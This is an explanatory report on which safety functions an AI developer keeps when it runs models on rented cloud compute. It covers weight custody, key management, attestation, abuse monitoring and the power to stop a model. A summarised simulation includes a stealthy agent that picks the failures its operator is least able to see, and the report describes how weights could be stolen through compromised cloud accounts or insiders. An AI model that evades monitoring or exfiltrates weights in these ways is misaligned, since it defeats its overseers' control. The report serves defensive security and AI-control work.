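# Which safety functions an AI developer should keep under its own control when it runs models on other companies' computers

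## What does a developer hand over when it rents computers?

Companies that build large AI models do much of their work on other companies' computers. A developer, the company that trains a model and answers for its safety, rents chips, storage and networks from a compute provider, which owns or operates the machines. Customers, the people and organisations that use the model, reach it through a service run by either the developer or the provider. Staff and software at each of these companies help handle users' questions and the model's answers, so each company can do part of the work of keeping the model safe and can also interfere with that work.

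Five safety functions matter most. Access control determines who can copy the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and run the model without the developer. Abuse monitoring uses automated or human checks to look for signs that people are using the model to cause serious harm, such as attacking a computer network. Containment limits which outside machines and data a model can reach when it works as an agent, running code and using tools with little supervision. Records let an investigator reconstruct what a user asked and what the model did. The power to stop a model ranges from cutting off one customer to shutting down every running copy. A developer directly controls a function when it can make and carry out decisions about it without another party's consent or help.

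### Why developers rent

The best figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, published in October 2026 for a stock-market listing and has since amended. The 10 November version lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and some payments run to 2045. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* names suppliers that include Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX, the chip companies AMD and Broadcom, and the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda.

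Anthropic must pay much of this money even if it doesn't use the capacity. It owes Google at least $121.3 billion, plus $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that SpaceX could receive up to $120.5 billion through 2029 for the use of its Nvidia chips, though either side can end those agreements on 90 days' notice.

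Developers rent computers in large part because chips are scarce. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes Anthropic telling investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". A company in that position takes chips from any supplier that has them, and Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

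Capital is the next constraint. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million that Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started. Other companies construct the buildings and buy the machines with money they raise on the strength of Anthropic's promise to pay rent. Renting is also faster. When demand exceeds the capacity that Anthropic ordered long in advance, the company buys more expensive short-term capacity. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts this short-term capacity at $5.0 billion for a single quarter.

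Anthropic plans to rent computing equipment even for its own data centres. Forlini reported that under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the equipment for $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Anthropic wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell rival models and, it warns, could put their own need for chips first.

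OpenAI, developer of the GPT models, has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, so investors and the public have no comparable schedule of what it rents and from whom. On 21 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google's cloud and said Microsoft was still its primary cloud partner, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026).

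Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to figures in Tom's Hardware. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. A provider's machines therefore hold unreleased models and unfinished experiments as well as customer traffic.

### The layers, from the ground up

It helps to think of a rented computer as a stack of layers, each with an operator.

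The lowest layer is the building and its power. The site operator controls who enters and can stop every machine in the hall by cutting the electricity. Its technicians can also pull out a disk or plug a device into a port. The next layer is the chips and their firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and runs underneath the operating system. Chip makers write most firmware, and whoever owns the machine usually installs the updates. An attacker who can replace the firmware can in principle hide from every check that runs above it.

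In a shared data centre, a third layer keeps tenants apart. It is typically a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, together with network rules that stop one tenant's traffic from reaching another's. If this layer fails, another tenant may be able to read the developer's data. Even when it works properly, the company that runs the hypervisor can ordinarily read the memory of every virtual machine on it.

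The control plane is the software administrators use to manage machines, networks, accounts and permissions. An administrator can use it to copy a disk, open a route to the internet, create an account with broad permissions or delete an entire installation with a few commands, without entering the data center.

The developer also hands over the model's weights, which are stored as files and fit on a handful of disks even for a large model. Encryption protects the stored files, but the machine has to decrypt the weights into the chips' memory before it can run the model. From then on, the file encryption no longer protects the weights from somebody who controls the machine.

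The serving software takes in requests, feeds them to the model and sends back the answers. It also determines which version of the model a customer gets, which standing instructions precede the customer's text, and what the system logs. Safety classifiers run alongside it. These are usually smaller models that score prompts and answers for dangerous content and can block them. The top layer is the customer accounts, which cover identity checks, billing, usage limits and bans. This layer holds the evidence that one person has split a harmful project across forty accounts, which someone who sees only one request at a time will miss.

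The order matters because the operator of a lower layer can usually watch or override the layers above it, but not the reverse. A developer can write its own serving software and run its own classifiers and still depend on the good conduct of the company that runs the hypervisor. Confidential computing weakens this rule by using hardware that keeps data encrypted while in use, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. It normally comes with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running, which the developer can check before releasing any secret to the machine. Neither technique stops the provider from switching the machine off.

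### Four arrangements

How much of the stack passes out of the developer's hands depends on what it rents or sells.

A developer can lease a whole cluster. The cluster's owner keeps the site and hardware running, and the developer, as sole tenant, installs nearly everything above the firmware. Anthropic Direct broadly follows this pattern.

A developer can instead rent machines in a large shared cloud, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud. The provider then also runs the hypervisor and the control plane, where the developer is one of many account holders. The developer still runs its own model on those machines and deals with its own customers.

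Third, a developer can sell its model through a managed model platform, such as Amazon Bedrock. The provider runs the model and offers it to customers under the provider's own accounts and billing.

Finally, the developer can deliver the model to a customer's closed network, which has no internet connection or only a heavily guarded one. The customer is typically a government body with secrets to protect. The developer supplies the weights and software, and may learn nothing about their use afterwards unless the customer chooses to report it.

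The table gives the usual operator of each layer. Contracts can move individual cells.

| Layer | Whole cluster leased from its owner | Machines in a large shared cloud | Managed model platform | Customer's closed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Owner | Provider | Provider | Customer or its contractor |
| Chips and firmware | Owner | Provider | Provider | Customer or its contractor |
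| Separation of tenants | Hardly needed, with one tenant | Provider | Provider | Customer or its contractor |
| Control plane | Owner for the hardware, developer for what it installs | Provider, with the developer as an account holder | Provider | Customer or its contractor |
| Stored weights | Developer, on the owner's disks | Developer, on the provider's disks | Provider, under contract with the developer | Customer, under contract with the developer |
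| Serving software | Developer | Developer | Provider | Customer or its contractor, often with the developer's software |
| Safety classifiers | Developer | Developer | On the provider's machines; the contract settles who supplies and adjusts them | Customer, if the contract requires them |
| Customer accounts | Developer | Developer, sometimes with the provider's sign-in and billing | Provider | Customer |

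A developer gives up the most control when it moves from a shared cloud to a managed platform, because it hands over the serving software and the customer accounts, where most detection of misuse takes place. In the earlier move from a leased cluster to a shared cloud, it gives up some layers that it never fully held. Sales through cloud companies can make up a large share of a developer's revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic drew 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from sales through the three big clouds' accounts, up from 11% in 2023.

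That 48% reflects who billed the customer, which is a poor guide to who ran the model. AWS customers can now buy Claude in two ways, which Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Platform on AWS* compares. With Bedrock, AWS operates the stack, sets the usage limits and processes the data. With Claude Platform on AWS, the customer still signs in with AWS credentials and pays through AWS, but Anthropic does those three jobs. For workspaces created on or after 18 September 2026, it does so largely on AWS infrastructure, which it uses to handle requests, run the model and store content. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, had placed the processing outside AWS's boundary. The same models may therefore run in the same company's data centres under the second arrangement or the third, but with different companies' staff operating the software.

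Google offers a similar choice. *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced a version of Claude that Anthropic manages, alongside the existing version that Google manages.

OpenAI's arrangement with Google, a private preview for selected businesses, is harder to classify. Mynavi News' *Google Cloud、OpenAIモデルを提供開始* (2026) reported that Google runs the models on dedicated infrastructure behind isolated gateways, and Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google Cloud processes the requests. All of this fits a managed platform. But Digital Matters noted that neither company had said who operates the serving software from day to day, which is the detail that would be most useful to know. Confidential computing and zero data retention (nobody stores prompts and responses after the service has answered)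 were still only planned.

Some government customers fall between the last two columns. Anthropic sends organisations that need FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5 (US government security levels for cloud services) to Bedrock, which AWS operates. These customers are still using a cloud company's service, which is less isolated than a fully closed network.

### One request through a managed platform

Suppose a hospital has built a tool that summarises referral letters using Claude, which it buys through Bedrock. When a doctor submits a letter, several parties can read, alter, record or block it. The rest of this section describes what those parties are technically able to do, although contracts and internal rules forbid much of it.

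The hospital's own software first adds instructions to the letter that the doctor never sees. It may also strip out the patient's name, keep a copy or refuse to send the letter. If an outside firm built or hosts the software, that firm may be able to do the same. The software then encrypts the request and sends it over the network. Network carriers can delay or drop the request and can see that the hospital is connecting to AWS, but they cannot read the letter.

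When the request reaches Bedrock, AWS checks the hospital's credentials and permissions and compares its use with the limits AWS has set. AWS can refuse the request if a permission is missing, the quota is used up or the account is suspended. It then has to decrypt the request, because a model cannot work on encrypted text. Until the answer leaves, the letter is readable on machines that AWS controls, unless confidential computing shields it.

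AWS can do all four things. Its serving software could add a sentence to the instructions, pass the request to a different version of the model, or edit the answer. Its classifiers could block the letter or the summary. AWS has to record the account and the amount of use anyway, for billing. It has strong commercial reasons not to tamper with a hospital's requests. The hospital relies on those reasons and on AWS's contract because it has no practical way to watch the machines itself.

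Other parties could interfere only through a fault or a crime. Another tenant might read the letter if the separation between tenants failed. The chip maker, or someone who had broken into its update process, might read it through altered firmware. An on-site technician could take the machine offline but would struggle to read anything from it.

Anthropic built the model but is not part of this path by default. On its product page *Claude Platform*, AWS promises Bedrock customers that it does not share their data with Anthropic or any third party. (Anthropic does require customers using its Fable and Mythos models to keep 30 days of records, which they can now hold in their own cloud, where Anthropic's software scans them and alerts the company without showing it the text, according to 24.kg's *Собственное облако клиента. Новую систему защиты данных представила Anthropic*.) Anthropic influences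 what happens to the doctor's request mainly through the refusals it trained into the model and the terms it agreed with AWS beforehand. If it suspected that somebody at the hospital was misusing Claude, it would have to ask AWS to look at the traffic or close the account.

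## How can a developer tell which functions it must keep?

Suppose somebody at the hospital in the last example used Claude to plan a cyberattack. Reporters would call Anthropic, which trained the model, but only AWS could have read the requests as they came in or closed the account. "Control" of safety covers five things that different companies can hold, so it is hard to say which company controls the safety of that service.

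Answering for a function means owing an explanation, and possibly money, when it fails. Deciding means setting the rules, such as which requests a classifier blocks or who may copy the weights. Operating means doing the daily work of running the classifier, patching the machines and reading the alerts. Seeing means having enough information to know what is happening. Stopping means being able to halt an action, an account or a whole model to prevent further damage.

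On Bedrock, Anthropic is accountable to the public for Claude's behaviour and shares in decisions through the terms it agreed with AWS. AWS operates the service, sees the traffic and can stop it. These roles can also be divided in other ways. The owner of a leased data hall can cut the power but may not see what the machines are doing. When Anthropic's software scans records that customers keep in their own clouds, Anthropic operates the check but cannot read the records.

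Companies can agree by contract which of them is accountable for a safety function and which makes decisions about it. Operating the function, monitoring it and stopping it depend on access to the machines, which someone has to build even if the contract promises it. A developer can therefore accept responsibility for a function it has no means of performing. Customers are already in a similar position. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

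### Who answers

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, is mainly about accountability. CoSAI's governing board approved it on 26 May. According to CoSAI's announcement (2026), contributors included Anthropic, Meta, Cisco, Intel and IBM, but not every member necessarily shares the views in the framework.

CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers. The business and usage layer holds the customer's policies and legal duties, and the information layer holds its data and the rules for using it. The application layer is the product built around the model. The platform layer is the computers and software that serve the model, and the model provider layer covers how the developer trains, tests and documents the model. CoSAI's main rule is that exactly one party should be accountable for each component or activity, so that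 the parties can't blame each other after an incident.

The framework requires platform providers to secure their infrastructure against unauthorised access, maintain their security certifications, offer encryption and tools for managing permissions, and notify others of incidents. "Model providers", CoSAI's term for developers, must train models securely, test them, document their limits and disclose vulnerabilities. Even within the platform layer, CoSAI makes the developer accountable for the model's safety and security systems, with the cloud company in support. For the computing infrastructure, the cloud company is accountable and the developer supports it.

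CoSAI illustrates the scheme with a chatbot that leaks personal data after an attacker puts hostile instructions into its input. The developer is responsible for the model's weakness to such instructions and for documenting it. The cloud company is responsible for the isolation that limits how far the damage spreads. The firm that built the chatbot is responsible for its filters and its access to the database, and the organisation using it for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. The example works because each party could have fixed its own part of the problem.

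The one-party rule can be hard to apply. CoSAI's table of the evidence each party should produce names two accountable parties for three of the five layers, including the platform layer, where they are the cloud company and the developer. This doesn't strictly break the rule, because a layer has many components, but the two companies must decide for themselves which of them is accountable for each component.

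CoSAI's framework also offers little guidance for a developer that is itself a tenant. It treats developers as suppliers that provide a model to a platform on which others build. A developer that rents machines to run its own model fits in only as an infrastructure customer, much like a firm that runs a free model on a virtual machine. For such customers, CoSAI's responsibility matrix marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". The legend defines "customer-owned" as full accountability for the customer, with no default controls from the provider, and "provider-managed" as ownership and operation by the provider, so the two labels cannot both apply to the same component. The matrix has no row for custody of the weights, and CoSAI leaves the penalties for failure to contracts and regulation. A developer can follow the framework in assigning each function to one named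 party, but it will need other grounds for choosing that party.

### Seeing and stopping

*Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (Lim, 2026) covers the problem from the customer's side. Lim, a safety adviser who has worked in payments, asked what an organisation can do about a model that may be working against it when other companies hold the weights and run the servers.

Lim answered this question with a simulation in which a scripted agent handled invented payment disputes and recommended that the bank hold a payment, release it or pass the case to a human. The agent could fail badly in four ways: a wrong recommendation on one case, a pattern of wrong ones across many cases, exposure of protected data, or a recommendation that affected the settlement of payments between banks. One version of the agent was honest but made occasional mistakes, another was careless, and a third was stealthy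 and chose the failures the operator was least able to see. Lim tested each version against ten methods of control, such as scoring its outputs for suspicion or sending doubtful cases to a reviewer, under 20 combinations of access. The tests also varied the alert thresholds, review budgets and random starting points, for a total of 27,000 conditions of 50 cases each, or 1.35 million cases.

The table gives averages across all conditions with the same kind of access. A gateway is a checkpoint that an agent's actions must pass before they take effect. A pinned model version is one that the supplier cannot replace without the customer's agreement.

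| Access | Serious failures | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| No gateway | 5.5% | 0.5% of interventions succeeded |
| Gateway | 3.1% | 39.5% of interventions succeeded |
| No logs of inputs and outputs | 6.2% | No failures explained afterwards |
| Partial logs | 5.0% | 37.4% of failures explained |
| Complete logs | 3.4% | 78.6% of failures explained |
| Model version can change without notice | Not reported | 5.3% of failures explained |
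| Pinned model version | Not reported | 99.9% of failures explained |
| Full set of tools | 4.5% | 84.5% of tasks completed |
| Restricted tools | 0.6% | 60.1% of tasks completed |

Lim concludes that logs let an operator see an agent's actions, while a gateway lets the operator stop them. Without a gateway, a monitor can raise an alarm about an action but usually cannot prevent it. Lim also set a demanding target of at most 1% serious failures with at least 75% of tasks done. With the honest agent, 90% of the access combinations could reach this target, compared with only 35% with the stealthy agent.

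These figures don't predict what would happen in a real bank, because Lim used no real payment data and scripted agents lack the ambiguity of a real model's output. Some results also follow from the set-up. The simulation makes the gateway the place where an operator can hold an action, so interventions were bound to nearly vanish without one. Lim tested 20 chosen combinations of access out of many, so the cases with a gateway may also have had better logs, and the gateway alone may not explain the gap in failures. But the distinction between seeing an action and stopping it doesn't depend on these figures, because an alert that arrives after a payment has gone out is too late to stop it.

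Lim's customer runs the business process but cannot look inside the model. A developer that sells through Bedrock has the opposite problem, since it knows the model but cannot see the traffic. A developer can use either of the two ways Lim describes to make up for missing access. It can pay for substitutes, such as audit rights and notice of changes, or it can limit what the system can do. Restricting the agent's tools reduced serious failures far more than a gateway did, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks. The equivalent for a developer would be to keep its most dangerous model off any platform where it cannot watch for misuse, and lose the sales it would have made there.

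### What banks and nuclear operators must keep

Banks faced this question before AI developers did. Guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA) prohibit a bank from delegating its management body's responsibility for all the bank's activities, and from outsourcing so much that it becomes an "empty shell". According to *EBA publishes revised Guidelines on Outsourcing Arrangements*, a commentary by the law firm Noerr, these are the only bans, and what they mean in detail varies from one institution to another. The guidelines don't list functions that a bank has to keep in-house, but they do require banks to identify their critical functions, such as those whose poor performance would seriously impair the reliability and continuity of their licensed business.

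For computing services, European banks now also follow the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). Under its *Article 28 General principles*, a financial firm that buys such services must "at all times, remain fully responsible" for its legal obligations. Its *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* requires the firm and its supplier to set out their rights and obligations clearly in one written document. TLT's *Overview of new proposed draft EBA guidelines* describes draft rules that would keep the full-responsibility requirement and the ban on empty shells for other kinds of service, and leave computing services under DORA.

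Under these rules, a bank remains responsible for the functions it outsources. The rules are less specific about what the bank must still be able to do once a supplier operates its systems. A bank can understand little of the software it depends on without coming close to being an empty shell.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is stricter on that point. Its inspectors use *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) to judge licensees, the companies licensed to run nuclear sites. A licensee may give safety work to contractors, but it must remain an "intelligent customer". Its own staff must know when work is needed, specify it, set the standard, supervise the contractor and judge the result before accepting it. They don't need to be able to do the detailed analysis themselves. If a contractor writes the safety case, the documented argument that a plant is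 safe, the licensee must understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it, and be able to lead in presenting the case to the regulator. ONR applies the same principle to reactor design when a licensee relies on an outside designer.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says that decisions about using and managing contractors contributed directly to accidents including the Buncefield oil depot fire of 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. It expects each licensee to have a "make or buy" policy in which commercial considerations may influence the choice but never override safety. Licensees must also assess how exposed they are to losing a contractor, and they are more exposed when the contractor's services are scarce and in demand, as AI chips are. A developer that uses chips from whichever supplier has them available would struggle to show an inspector that safety had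 guided its choice.

The comparison with nuclear operators is limited because a nuclear contractor works on the licensee's site, under the licensee's supervision, while a developer that rents computers relies on a site its contractor controls. The developer must negotiate for the access that a nuclear operator has by default, or design its systems so that it can check the contractor's work remotely.

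### Five criteria and their limits

Lim's results and these older rules point to five reasons for a developer to keep a function: the harm from a failure is irreversible, only the developer has the knowledge to do the job, the other party has a conflicting interest, delay would be harmful, or the developer cannot verify the other party's work. Each reason settles only some cases.

Severity and reversibility come first in Lim's list of considerations for how much access a customer should demand. For a developer, the clearest case of irreversible harm involves placing a copy of the weights on a new site. If an outsider obtains that copy, nobody can recall it, so the developer should approve every copy itself. Reversibility gives a less clear answer about who should close suspicious accounts. A provider that wrongly shuts out a hospital can restore its access the next day, although some patients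 may have suffered, whereas leaving a guilty account open may let through an attack that nobody can undo. This is a reason to act quickly, but it does not settle which company should act.

**Knowledge.** The developer tests its models before anyone else can use them, so it is best placed to judge whether a new one is safe to release and which requests its classifiers should block. Even Wang, who otherwise wants to limit developers' authority, accepts that they need strong powers over release and catastrophic risk.

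Wang would give the final say over an agent's actions inside a customer's network to the organisation that bears the consequences. If an agent tries to change a setting in a payment system, for example, the developer sees a command, while the customer knows whether the change is routine, what depends on it and who must approve it. The customer comes out ahead on five of the six criteria in Wang's scorecard, but Wang chose the criteria and is promoting a particular system for approving agents' actions. The argument is persuasive when the damage stays inside the customer's business. It is weaker when an agent might attack a third party, because the customer knows its own systems, the developer knows how the model tends to misbehave, and somebody else bears the consequences.

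A developer should keep control of a safety function if the compute provider has a conflicting interest in the outcome. For example, after a break-in, the provider may face claims and lose business if an investigation finds that the thieves reached the model's weights. The developer should therefore have enough records of its own to investigate without relying on the provider's account.

The same reasoning helps less in deciding who should cut off a customer that spends heavily and behaves badly. The provider would lose revenue, but so would a developer that, like Anthropic, makes much of its money through the big clouds. Moving the decision from AWS to Anthropic would replace one financially interested party with another. If that financial interest is the concern, an outside reviewer makes more sense than either company.

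**Urgency.** When delay would make matters worse, the power to act should go to the company that would notice the problem first and is close enough to act. If a developer finds that a model version it has just released is behaving dangerously, it should be able to halt that version without asking the provider. If an intruder enters the data hall at night, the response should be left to the provider's guards, who are already in the building. In some emergencies either company could be the first to notice and able to act, so both should have the power.

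A developer can't verify some of the work a provider does. When a lease ends, the provider promises to delete the weights. It can produce logs and a certificate, but no inspection can prove that no copy remains anywhere. The developer therefore needs a way to make any leftover copy useless, which depends on who holds the encryption keys.

A developer can check part of a provider's abuse monitoring by opening an ordinary account, sending test requests and counting how many get through. It cannot tell from outside whether the provider's reviewers read their alerts or would notice one person spreading a project across many accounts. Whether the tests are enough depends on how much of the danger comes from misuse spread out in this way, which the developer may not know.

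A developer that meets one of these criteria does not have to keep the whole function. Superior knowledge is a reason to keep the decision but not the daily work. The risk of harm from delay is a reason to keep a power to stop. A conflict of interest is a reason to keep an independent view of what happened. The case for keeping everything is strongest when the harm is irreversible and the developer cannot verify the work, because an intelligent customer protects itself by rejecting bad work, and in this case it would discover the bad work too late or not at all.

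### When the provider is better at the job

A large compute provider may well secure machines better than the developer can. It has run data centres for longer, can employ specialists in firmware and hypervisors, and learns from attacks on many tenants. A developer that took over this work to keep control could lose the model weights through inexperience.

This objection is mostly right about operating the lower layers, and the five criteria support it. The provider knows more about its buildings and machines, can act on them faster, and wants to keep intruders out as much as the developer does. CoSAI makes the provider accountable for the computing infrastructure, and ONR lets nuclear licensees buy expertise they lack.

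But the provider's skill protects the developer mainly from outsiders. It helps much less against a dishonest administrator at the provider, who already has access to the machines, or against a business decision that goes against the developer. The developer also has to know that the provider has this skill. As minimum evidence from a cloud company, CoSAI lists an auditor's report on its security controls, a summary of hired testers' attempts to break in, and commitments on how it will handle incidents. These documents offer little more than reassurance unless the developer's staff can spot what the testers left out.

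Such staff are expensive and hard to find, and a small developer may have none. ONR allows a licensee to fill gaps in its core safety team with contractors, provided they train and work under the licensee's arrangements. An outside reactor designer never counts as part of that team, however much it knows about the plant. By the same rule, a developer could hire independent security engineers to check a provider's work but could not rely on the provider's own engineers for this.

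## Who should hold the keys to the model weights?

A developer can encrypt the weights it stores on a provider's disks, but somebody has to hold the key, and a model runs only on decrypted weights. The developer therefore has to decide who can decrypt the stored files and who can access the decrypted weights. The case for keeping control is strong here, because nobody can undo a theft and the developer may never learn of one.

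A stolen copy is also cheap to use. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). A thief also needs the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), but might work it out from the weights.

### What the provider's staff could do

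A storage administrator at the provider can copy the encrypted files. The copy is useless without the key, but the administrator can keep it in case the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on running models inside protected hardware, lists this as a risk even when the encryption is sound.

Weights in memory are more exposed, because the provider controls the hardware and software beneath them. Its hypervisor operators, control-plane administrators and technicians can all reach the weights without a password from the developer.

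An intruder who steals a provider administrator's credentials gains the same powers. An attacker can also get in through the developer's own cloud account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a developer's administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights in storage and looks up which key encrypted them. The attacker then adds a permission to that key's policy and asks AWS to decrypt the weights, without ever having to break the encryption.

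### Accounts and approvals

The developer can make that last attack harder by running its own identity system, which records who its staff are, how they prove their identity and what each of them may access. Each provider's control plane can accept sign-ins from this system, so when an engineer leaves, the developer can end their access at every provider by closing one account.

Two-person approval protects against a stolen password or a single dishonest employee. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes an arrangement in which nobody has standing access to critical systems. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Outside testers need similar limits. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists stolen credentials and lingering access among the risks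 of letting evaluators in.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. As a compromise, RAND suggests giving researchers tools that let them use the weights without being able to copy them.

The developer's approval system controls access to the weights only for the developer's own staff. The provider's administrators have a separate means of access, which only the provider can restrict. AWS says it has done so with its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, which it designed to give its operators no access. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, AWS repeats this guarantee in its service terms, and the security firm NCC Group has checked the design.

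That is better evidence than most customers get, since outsiders can rarely verify a provider's internal restrictions. But a review covers the system only on a certain date, and AWS decides what changes afterwards. Even a provider that has blocked its staff from accessing virtual machines usually keeps a control plane that lets staff shut down, copy or reconfigure those machines.

### Where to keep the key

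Cloud companies sell key management services, which keep keys inside a protected system and use them on request. For a large file such as a set of weights, one key encrypts the file and a master key in the service encrypts that key. A thief with permission to use the service can decrypt the file's key without obtaining the master key, and anyone who can edit the access policy can grant that permission.

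The developer has four places to choose from.

| Where the key is | What this prevents | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| With the provider, as part of ordinary disk encryption | Somebody reading a stolen or discarded disk | Decrypt the weights at any time |
| In the provider's key service, under the developer's policy | Decryption by accounts that the policy doesn't name | Bypass the policy, since it runs the service |
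| On the developer's own key server, outside the provider | Decryption of stored copies without the developer's server | Read the weights in memory after the server has released the key, unless the hardware prevents it |
| Inside the protected hardware that runs the model | Theft of the key from any key server, including the developer's | Switch the machine off, or attack the hardware by hand |

The provider's key service is the most convenient option because it can already recognise the provider's protected machines. But the developer's policy restricts the provider only as long as the provider's staff and software follow it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a developer who uses such a service can no longer claim that the provider is unable to read the weights. They say the same of any key service that is protected only by software rules and controlled by someone other than the model's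 owner.

A developer that wants to keep the keys from the provider needs its own key server, on its own premises or in another company's cloud. It has to secure the server and its connection to the provider's machines, and write code that correctly checks the machines requesting keys. A small developer could easily do this worse than AWS would. Running a separate key server also adds a new way for the service to fail, because machines that restart while the key server is down cannot load the model.

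RAND's two highest security levels in effect require the last option in the table, where the protected hardware creates the key and the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that some of this hardware has no permanent storage, so the key has to be kept in the memory of a machine that is always on. A power cut would destroy the key, and the developer would have to encrypt and deliver the weights again.

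Whichever option it chooses, the developer benefits from using a different key at each site. When a lease ends, it can delete that site's key, which makes any encrypted copy left on the provider's disks unreadable. Deleting the key doesn't affect copies of the decrypted weights made while the model was running. To catch misuse earlier, the developer can log every use of the key. For its riskiest models, it can also keep the key server disconnected except when a machine needs to load the weights. Withholding keys can also stop a model from starting, which a later section covers.

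### Releasing the key only to approved software

When a machine in the provider's data center requests the key from the developer's key server, the server cannot inspect the machine directly. It relies on attestation for evidence of what the machine is running.

As the machine starts, a security chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software before that software runs. The program that will handle the weights runs in an enclave, an area of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, and creates a new pair of keys for this one exchange. The hardware signs a document containing the fingerprints and the public key. The developer's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only the program in that enclave can decrypt it, and sends it. If someone at the provider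 has added code that copies the weights, the fingerprints won't match and the server won't send the key.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) applied this idea to serving Claude. Most of the serving software changes often, so Anthropic would leave it outside the protected area. A small program called a loader would run on a separate virtual machine, decrypt the weights, pass them to the AI chips and return encrypted answers. The loader would accept only code that several engineers had reviewed and Anthropic's build system had then signed. Taking over the rest of the serving software would therefore not give an intruder access to the weights. Anthropic described this as early research and said it was too soon to predict what it would deploy.

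Attestation proves which software is running, but someone still has to establish that the software is safe. The developer and the provider can both read the source code, but whichever of them compiles it could add hidden code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each company compile the program separately and compare the results, which works only if the same source always produces an identical file. An old version with a known flaw also has a genuine fingerprint. An attacker could run that version and use the flaw to reach the weights, so the developer has to remove old versions from its approved list promptly.

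It also matters who signs the attestation. With AWS's Nitro Enclaves, AWS's own hypervisor produces it, so a developer that relies on it is trusting AWS to report honestly on its own systems. Cohere, which sells an encrypted service called Model Vault, has an Intel service check the evidence instead, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. The provider then cannot produce a false result by itself. But NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that these protections don't help if an attacker compromises the administrator who controls the release of keys. The developer's key server therefore needs two-person approval as much as the weights do.

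### Protecting the weights on AI chips

A server's main processor, the CPU, runs ordinary software and sends the model's heavy calculations to AI chips. An enclave on the CPU alone would leave the weights exposed once they moved to those chips. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics chip to support confidential computing. In its confidential mode, the H100 isolates the code and data it holds from the rest of the machine. But the CPU still starts the work and handles the weights in readable form, so it needs an enclave too.

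In a white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to avoid having to trust the CPU. If the chip can obtain the key itself, the CPU only forwards encrypted data that it cannot read. If the chip can't do this, the developer can extend the CPU's enclave by arranging the hardware so that only the enclave can communicate with the chip. The weights then travel from the enclave to the chip unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the protection "is not airtight".

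Anthropic runs Claude on chips from four makers, and in June 2025 it said that not every AI chip fully supported confidential computing and that the features for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established. It would therefore rely on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. The loader could protect the weights from an intruder in Anthropic's serving software, but a dishonest administrator of the provider's hypervisor remained a danger.

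The white paper also treats an AI chip as a single device and leaves out the connections between chips, although a frontier model runs on many chips. It covers only inference, the work of answering requests, although Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on other work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention that a developer could also train inside an enclave, or destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has made an encrypted version. Otherwise a thief could steal the unencrypted copy left over from training.

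When all the hardware supports confidential computing, the provider can do much less. NVIDIA says that host administrators can no longer read the memory or find unencrypted weights on a disk. The remaining risks it lists include flaws in the software that runs the model, physical attacks, and side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long a calculation takes. Cohere's *Security Model* lists similar risks for Model Vault and adds that the operator can still see the size and timing of messages, see which model a customer calls, and stop or restart the machine.

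### Slowing down a theft

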